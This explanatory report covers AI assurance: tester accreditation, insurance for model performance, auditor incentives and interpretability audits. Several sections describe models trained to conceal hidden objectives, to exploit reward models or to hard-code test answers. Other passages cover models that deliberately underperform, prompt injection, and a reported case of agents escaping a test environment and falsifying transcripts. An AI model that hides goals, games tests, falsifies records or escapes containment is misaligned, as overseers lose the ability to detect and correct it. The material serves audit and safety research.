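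The testers' arithmetic is also worth checking. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, which tested Changi Airport's chatbot, writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no failure is about 37%, so the confidence is only 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A customer who relied on the smaller number would badly misjudge how safe the chatbot was.

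### From pilot to accreditation

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the program has tested 30 applications, including some AI agents, in 14 sectors since the pilot began.

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to accredit testers, and in May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, reportedly the first in Asia (Singapore Economic Development Board website, EDB, 2026). The foundation will assess firms' technical competence, finances and readiness, and firms must show that they can deliver what they advertise. Seven firms, including PwC, expressed early interest, and six of them had been testers in the pilot. In October IMDA presented the scheme together with a guide to testing AI agents (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*,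 2026). The guide covers which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026).

Accreditation should help buyers avoid incompetent testers. It would help more if the foundation gave two firms the same application and compared their findings, as FinRegLab did with explanation software. Some pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result, but the pilot didn't measure how much testers' results differed.

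### Insuring a model's performance

An insurer has a stronger reason than a tester to assess an AI model correctly, because the insurer loses money if its assessment is wrong. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first policy on an AI model, a fraud detector, in 2018. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three kinds of cover under the name aiSure. One backs a guarantee that a vendor gives its customers, another covers a company's losses from AI it uses itself, and the third covers lawsuits, such as those alleging discrimination.

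Before setting a price, Munich Re reviews how the client built and monitors the model, then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to fall short. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj, a market research firm, that the review also covers how people labeled the data and whether their labeling stays consistent over time. The labels later determine whether the model has failed and the insurer must pay.

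The insurer pays when an event defined in the policy occurs, even if nobody is legally at fault. In one example, the vendor of a fraud detector promises to catch every fraud, and Munich Re pays the customer's loss whenever the software misses one. In another, from a Munich Re sales page, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". That trigger could be hard to apply, since two valuers often disagree about the same house.

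In February 2026, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic began offering AI vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover for defined performance failures (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to a vendor's other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. A hospital that suffers a loss may therefore have to establish whether the model performed badly or someone installed it carelessly to know which insurer should pay.

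Armilla, a Toronto company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 for legal claims over AI tools that underperform. Armilla first assesses how well the tool performs, and the policy pays only if performance later falls below that level, so it would not cover a tool that was mediocre when assessed and stayed that way.

### What an insurer must know to set a price

In the basic calculation, the insurer multiplies the chance of each outcome by what it would then pay, and adds up the results. For example, a bank might face 1,000 attempted frauds a year, worth €2,000 each. In a normal year its fraud detector misses 5%, or 50. In a bad year, when criminals change their methods, it misses 15%, or 150. The insurer puts the chance of a bad year at 10%. The table compares two guarantees, ignoring small random variations in the number of misses.

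| What the vendor guarantees | Payout in a normal year | Payout in a bad year | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches every fraud | €100,000 | €300,000 | €120,000 |
| The detector catches 95% of frauds | €0 | €200,000 | €20,000 |

The insurer adds something for its costs, its profit and the risk that its estimates are wrong. To do the calculation, it must know how many frauds there are, what each one costs, how often the detector misses them now, and how often and how badly the detector's performance might decline. For a fraud detector, the insurer can estimate most of these from past performance data, because the bank usually finds out eventually which payments were fraudulent.

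A guarantee to catch every fraud sounds better than a guarantee to catch 95%, but it is weaker evidence of quality. A vendor can offer it with a detector that misses 50 frauds a year, as long as someone pays a premium large enough to cover the misses. The 95% guarantee pays out only if the detector gets worse, so its premium depends mainly on how likely the insurer thinks that is. If the true chance of a bad year were 20%, the expected payout on the 95% guarantee would double to €40,000, while the expected payout on the full guarantee would rise by only a sixth. Either guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flags every payment catches every fraud.

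A buyer who knows the premium and the maximum payout can work out roughly how likely the insurer thinks a payout is. If the insurer charges €30,000 for the 95% guarantee and would pay €200,000 in a year when the model falls short, it presumably puts the chance of such a year at 15% or less, since otherwise it would expect to lose money. Munich Re says that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. It doesn't publish premiums for particular models, but a vendor confident in its product could publish the premium for its own model.

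An insurer also needs to look beyond expected payouts when many customers depend on the same language model. Suppose it sells 100 of the 95% guarantees and pays an average of ten claims a year, or €2 million. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of paying more than 20 claims in a year is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 products run on one company's model and a bad update would make them fail together, the insurer has a 10% chance of paying €20 million. Insurers may respond by capping their cover or charging more, even for a vendor whose own work is excellent.

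None of this applies easily to explanations, because nobody learns the true reason a complex model refused a loan, so no obvious event would trigger payment. An insurer could instead base payment on a test. For instance, the test could improve the inputs named in a sample of refusal letters, and the insurer would pay if, in more than a tenth of cases, the estimated risk did not fall. Neither Munich Re nor any of the labs described earlier appears to offer such a policy.

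### What insurance leaves out

Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, discussed below, do not appear to have published how many AI claims they have received or paid. Munich Re has sold this cover for eight years, so its records would be good evidence of how often insured models fail. Without such records, a buyer can't tell whether a policy pays promptly or hardly ever pays. Still, an insured promise is more useful than Pieces Technologies' guarantee of its error rate, which didn't say what the company would pay.

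Worse, Munich Re tells vendors in its sales material that a guarantee can shorten sales by removing the need for long trials at the customer's premises, known as proofs of concept or POCs. It asks, "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A trial on the customer's own cases is the best test most buyers will get. A bank that skips it may recover some money after a failure, but the applicants it wrongly refused still won't get their loans.

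Insurance against discrimination lawsuits raises a similar problem. Munich Re gives the example of a company that uses "black-box AI" to screen job applications or prioritize patients. The insurance rewards the company for testing its model for bias only if testing lowers the premium. Without that discount, the policy still protects the company from the consequences of not testing.

### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

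The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a US startup that combines a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents. It announced $15 million in seed funding in July 2025, and its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and that outside auditors do the checking. The controls cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads. AIUC-1 is therefore closer to a product test than SOC 2 is. But it concerns how an agent behaves, so a bank would learn little from a certificate about whether the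 agent's explanations are faithful.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents, obtained both the certificate and insurance, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says that the certificate addresses the risks of hallucinations, unauthorized actions, data leaks and security weaknesses, and that leading insurers are confident in the approach. The terms a buyer would most want to see do not seem to be public, including what triggers payment, what the policy excludes and what it costs.

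Kvist's statement suggests that other insurers carry at least part of the risk, and how it is split affects AIUC's incentives. AIUC has a reason to set a demanding standard if it pays when a certified agent fails, but if it mainly earns fees while others pay the claims, it has a reason to certify as many customers as the insurers will tolerate. AIUC also tries to influence official policy. Its *Response to Consultation* comments on proposals for how financial firms should adopt AI from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Regulators reading such advice should remember that AIUC would profit from rules that favored certificates.

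### Britain tries to build a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies sell AI assurance in Britain, a market worth about £1 billion in 2024. It also says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Some organizations issue certificates for skills in AI assurance, but none of them is accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Assurance firms told the government that they often can't get the information they need, because clients want to protect trade secrets or don't see the risks.

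The government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because it judged standards for AI testing too new to support the other two options. This cautious choice is probably right, since certifying a method suggests that experts agree on it. But a qualified auditor will still get poor results from a poor test. The roadmap also excludes the certification of AI products, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out whether a particular explanation tool works.

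UKAS says it is working on accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like SOC 2, the standard covers how a company is run, so a certificate would not show that a given model is accurate.

There has been slow progress since then. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, for a Centre for AI Measurement (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). In June the government launched a consortium under the professional body BCS, for an initial year, to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurers need and list the information that clients should give them. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK acknowledged that customers want assurance but that a profession able to provide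 it credibly "does not yet" exist.

In September the consortium was still working on all three tasks. techUK's *One year on* (2026), which announced that month's progress meeting, warns that without common measures, buyers will find assurers' claims hard to verify or compare. Buyers have the same problem with vendors. The measurement center may do more to solve it than a code of ethics, because it could give all testers the same measures.

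In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which techUK published on 30 November, Buckley (2026) calls for suppliers to reuse evidence from one customer to the next, which would save a lot of money. But testers in Singapore seldom used standard test sets, except for general risks such as offensive content, because most failures depended on how a particular organization used the model. A bank can therefore reuse a supplier's security audit more safely than another bank's accuracy test.

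techUK is the technology industry's trade association, and it leads the consortium's industry advisory group. It knows the market well, but its members include companies that will sell or undergo the audits. The consortium's core members also include the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which may provide some balance.

### Do markets reward strict checks or lenient ones?

The best argument for paid checks is that insurers lose money on bad ones. techUK reports that insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover, and that investors ask for it before buying into a company. If certified products fail as often as others, insurers have a reason to ignore the certificate, and vendors will have less reason to pay for it. Over some years, insurance claims could show which tests predict failure, which no vendor's case study can do. But this works only for losses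 that someone notices and claims for, and a borrower who is given a plausible but false reason for a refusal doesn't know there is anything to claim.

One argument against these checks is that the vendor normally chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose another next year. Suppose one certifier fails 40% of applicants and another fails 5%. Most vendors will prefer the second unless buyers know the difference, and buyers can't know it if failures stay secret. Testers may also want other work from the same clients. PwC, for example, sells help with building AI systems as well as testing them. This doesn't show that PwC was lenient with Standard Chartered, but the public has no results to judge by.

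There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such incentives matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment that the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013, some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

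Banks that buy from the same AI vendors could copy most of this. They could pay into a common fund, let someone other than the vendor pick the tester, and have a second firm repeat a tenth of the work. They would also have to agree in advance to share the results, good or bad. Upstart accepted some of these conditions when it agreed to be monitored.

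## Testing tools on models with known hidden flaws

For most AI models, nobody knows the true reason for an answer, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. The FinRegLab researchers had this problem with refused credit applicants. The randomisation test that Lexsi Labs misnamed can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the model, but it can't show that an explanation is correct.

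One remedy is to test the tool on a model with a planted flaw. A hospital could train a copy of its summary model to play down one drug's side effects and give the copy to investigators who don't know which drug it is. It could then compare how many find the problem with and without a vendor's tool. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

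### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reinforcement learning often uses a *reward model* to score the answers of the model being trained, and reward models have blind spots. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such blind spots, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal this objective when questioned. For example, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the finished model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong.

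Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they credited SAEs, prompts designed to provoke the behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

This doesn't show that the teams succeeded because they could look inside the model. They also had the training data, where the invented documents described the blind spots, so a good text search could have revealed most of the answer. A bank that buys a language model seldom gets the training data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill or luck.

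### AuditBench and its 56 flawed models

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat the experiment once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used a software investigator and many more flawed models. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

One set of test models was made from Llama 3.3 70B, a free model from Meta. Each copy was trained to have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The training used either conversations that show the flaw or documents that describe it, along with one of two methods for teaching the model not to admit it. These combinations make 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

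The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the flawed model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of flawed model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
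| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of answering a question. The second has it write what the user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it was trained on. The third, prefilling, forces it to start its answer with words the investigator picks. All three helped only when another model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

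Tools that read or change a model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest group of models, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger type of concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The SAEs in this test came from Goodfire, which had released them for free, so AuditBench is a rare outside test of something the firm made. They gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one flaw, a bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. The SAE had shown features related to AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy. But with three other tools, the investigator found the same flaw in 14 or 15 runs. These results don't show how well Silico, the product Goodfire now sells, would perform, since it may use better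 methods.

The scoring was also generous. A bank would have to follow up all ten guesses, and usually at least nine would be wrong. Every model had a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would lead investigators to report a flaw in a sound model.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked separately whether each tool's output contained clues to the flaw. Some tools did well on that check but still failed to help the investigator. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

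The investigator often left a tool unused. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. When it read summaries of the Petri transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real ones.

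Sometimes the investigator saw the right clue and didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

This problem doesn't show up in a sales demonstration because the presenter already knows which feature to point at. A bank's validation team would start with thousands of features and no idea what was wrong. Experienced people or a stronger model may do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but a vendor should have to show that they do.

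A newer method might narrow the gap by turning a model's internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that this requires an informative description. On an auditing benchmark with one deliberately misaligned model, investigators using this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the training data.

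This is a better result for internal tools than AuditBench's, but it comes from the tool's developers at Anthropic. The training does not directly reward true descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tester examines, so testers should confirm findings by other means. Anthropic has released the training code and versions for popular free models, so outsiders can try to repeat the results.

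### Planted and natural flaws

A tool that can find a planted flaw, such as a rule about surnames, may still miss natural ones. Planting a flaw usually means training the model briefly on one narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's internal activity. A natural bias may instead come from millions of ordinary documents and have no single location. Information related to race had no single location in FinRegLab's credit models either.

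The tools' success also depends heavily on how the models were trained. With the same 14 flaws, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that developed its flaws by accident.

How much a tool helps also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test on clinical models with planted biases. Three internal tools helped an investigator find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find. Models that put their bias into words more often were also much easier to catch by ordinary questioning (a correlation of 0.79). These results suggest that if a hospital's model had a bias it never put into words, that bias would be among the harder ones to detect.

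A tool's failure to find a planted flaw is probably more informative than its success. If it misses a fault that someone put there on purpose, a buyer has little reason to expect it to find a subtler one.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether a benefit measured on planted flaws carries over to natural behavior, and proposes using counterfactual experiments to judge explanations of natural behavior. A bank could run such an experiment on its own loan summaries by asking one group of staff with the tool and another without it to predict whether a different address would change a particular summary. The bank would then change the address, run the model and check which predictions were right. The test doesn't require knowing the true explanation, but it covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

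### What an outside tester can see

The tests an outsider can run depend on how much access the system's owner gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The last column applies these levels to a bank's loan-summary model.

| Access | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | Test questions and attempts to provoke failures | Change the applicant's surname and compare the summaries |
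| Some internal information ("grey box") | Attacks guided by word probabilities; probes, if the tester gets internal activity | Check whether a probe can read ethnic origin |
| Full access to the model and its weights ("white box") | Stronger attacks, switching off components, further training to bring out hidden abilities | Switch off a feature for surnames and run the case again |
| Training data, code and internal records ("outside the box") | Tracing a fault to its source and choosing better tests | Look for biased loan decisions in the training data |

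The last level does not depend on the others. A tester can have a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers and leave the fault in place. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, which sample conversations can't rule out. If a probe of the model's internal activity can't distinguish liberal users from conservative ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike, though not proof, since a better probe might succeed.

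*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing outputs because such tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks for its owner, and show what the system will actually do, whereas an interpretability tool may give a wrong picture of the model. The paper treats access to outputs as the minimum for a useful audit and does not settle when an auditor needs more.

AuditBench gives some support to both sides. Its best tools used only the model's outputs, but they required control over the format of the input text, which companies that rent out closed models often don't allow. Ordinary chat revealed the flaw in only about a third of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and others in which testers with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

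A bank testing a model for bias should probably start with the model's outputs, because testing them is inexpensive and measures what applicants experience. The bank needs deeper access to the model when it wants to know why a summary changed or suspects the supplier of preparing for the test.

### Why firms refuse, and what they could offer instead

Casper and colleagues say developers limit access mainly for two reasons. A leak could give away trade secrets or let someone misuse the model, and an audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage the firm's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Leaks are a fair concern that a firm can manage. The chance that an audit would expose such problems is a good reason for customers to insist on one.

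Some companies have lobbied to limit access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Sengupta and colleagues at Lexsi Labs, by contrast, call for independent interpretability audits and public benchmarks, though they acknowledge that competitors may resist because of intellectual property.

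Casper and colleagues describe several compromises between giving testers access to a model and protecting its weights. A firm could let testers run programs on the model remotely without letting them copy the weights. Some results could still allow a tester to reconstruct the weights, so the two sides would need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. Testers could also develop their programs on a mock model and have the firm run them on the real one. This is safer for the firm, but testers must trust the firm to run the programs properly. Alternatively, testers could work in a secure room on the firm's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit power plants. The law could also require testers to maintain confidentiality and independence, as it does financial auditors.

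Outside investigators can be let into a lab without being given access to the model they are investigating. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, but they couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR did not mention interpretability in its 91-page report.

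A customer that negotiates a visit for testers should get the details in writing, including which version of the model they can run, which tools they can bring and who decides what they publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

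### Designing a fair trial

A group of banks or hospitals could test a commercial tool without access to anyone's private model. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their flawed models and the software for making more, so the group would need only a copy of the vendor's product and some computing power.

Someone other than the vendor should make new models for the trial, because the vendor may have tuned its tool on the public ones. The flaws should resemble what the customer worries about, such as harsher summaries for applicants with foreign names. The testers should plant the flaws using several training methods and include some models without planted flaws to measure false alarms. The vendor could practice on a separate set, just as Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools.

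The testers would then assign investigators at random to three groups. The first can only chat with the model, the second can also use a simple aid, such as a helper model that writes varied prompts, and the third can chat and use the vendor's tool. Everyone gets the same amount of time, perhaps one working day per model, and nobody sees the same model twice. If learning to use the tool takes a week, the testers should include that week when they report how much time the tool requires.

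Before the trial starts, the testers should write down what counts as finding a flaw, how many guesses each investigator gets and how much improvement would justify the tool's price. Allowing each investigator one main diagnosis is more realistic than allowing ten. The people who grade the answers shouldn't know who had the tool, and the vendor must agree in advance to publication, whatever the result.

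The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose investigators find 8 of 10 flaws with the tool and 5 of 10 with the simple aid. Chance alone could easily split the 13 successes this unevenly. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the tool made no difference. Researchers usually want the p-value to be below 0.05. The table shows the same success rates in trials of different sizes.

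| Attempts per group | Found with the tool | Found with the simple aid | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 16 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 32 | 20 | 0.009 |

If the two groups' true success rates are 80% and 50%, a trial needs about 45 attempts per group for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If each attempt takes a working day, the trial would take 90 working days, or about 720 hours. That is a lot of work, but not much more than the roughly 620 hours PwC and Standard Chartered spent testing one email tool in Singapore.

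Detecting smaller benefits requires much larger trials. Testers would need almost 900 attempts per group to detect an improvement from 40.2% to 46.9%, the gain from internal tools on AuditBench's easiest models. That many attempts is practical only with software investigators. AuditBench had 896 runs per tool, 16 on each model, but runs on the same model are not independent tests, so testing more flaws would improve such a trial more than adding runs.

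### The state of the science in December 2026

On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

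One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Hsu's proposal that banks use written reasoning to trace faults. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems, whose causes often depend on what was happening inside the model.

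Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So a vendor that promises a bank a complete account of how a large language model reached its answer is promising more than Anthropic's researchers can deliver for their own models, even with full access to the weights.

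*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has enough methods but lacks good ways to judge them. It proposes judging a finding by whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and whether that decision turns out well. A hospital could ask a vendor which customers have changed a model because of its tool, and what happened next.

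Critics fault researchers for comparing interpretability tools only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". The comparison should include ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often did better than interpretability tools in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models. Many studies also use small models and simple tasks, so their results may not hold for the systems that companies use.

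The computer scientist David Bau objects that nobody can predict which research will prove useful, so curiosity is a good enough reason to do it. Orgad and colleagues accept this for some research. As an example of an unexpected benefit, they cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But Bau's argument can't justify what a vendor charges a hospital, because the hospital is paying for a benefit now.

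Regulators would most like to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues consider the problem of showing this largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. So if an interpretability tool finds nothing wrong with a model, a hospital still has good reason to keep checking the model's answers against patients' records.
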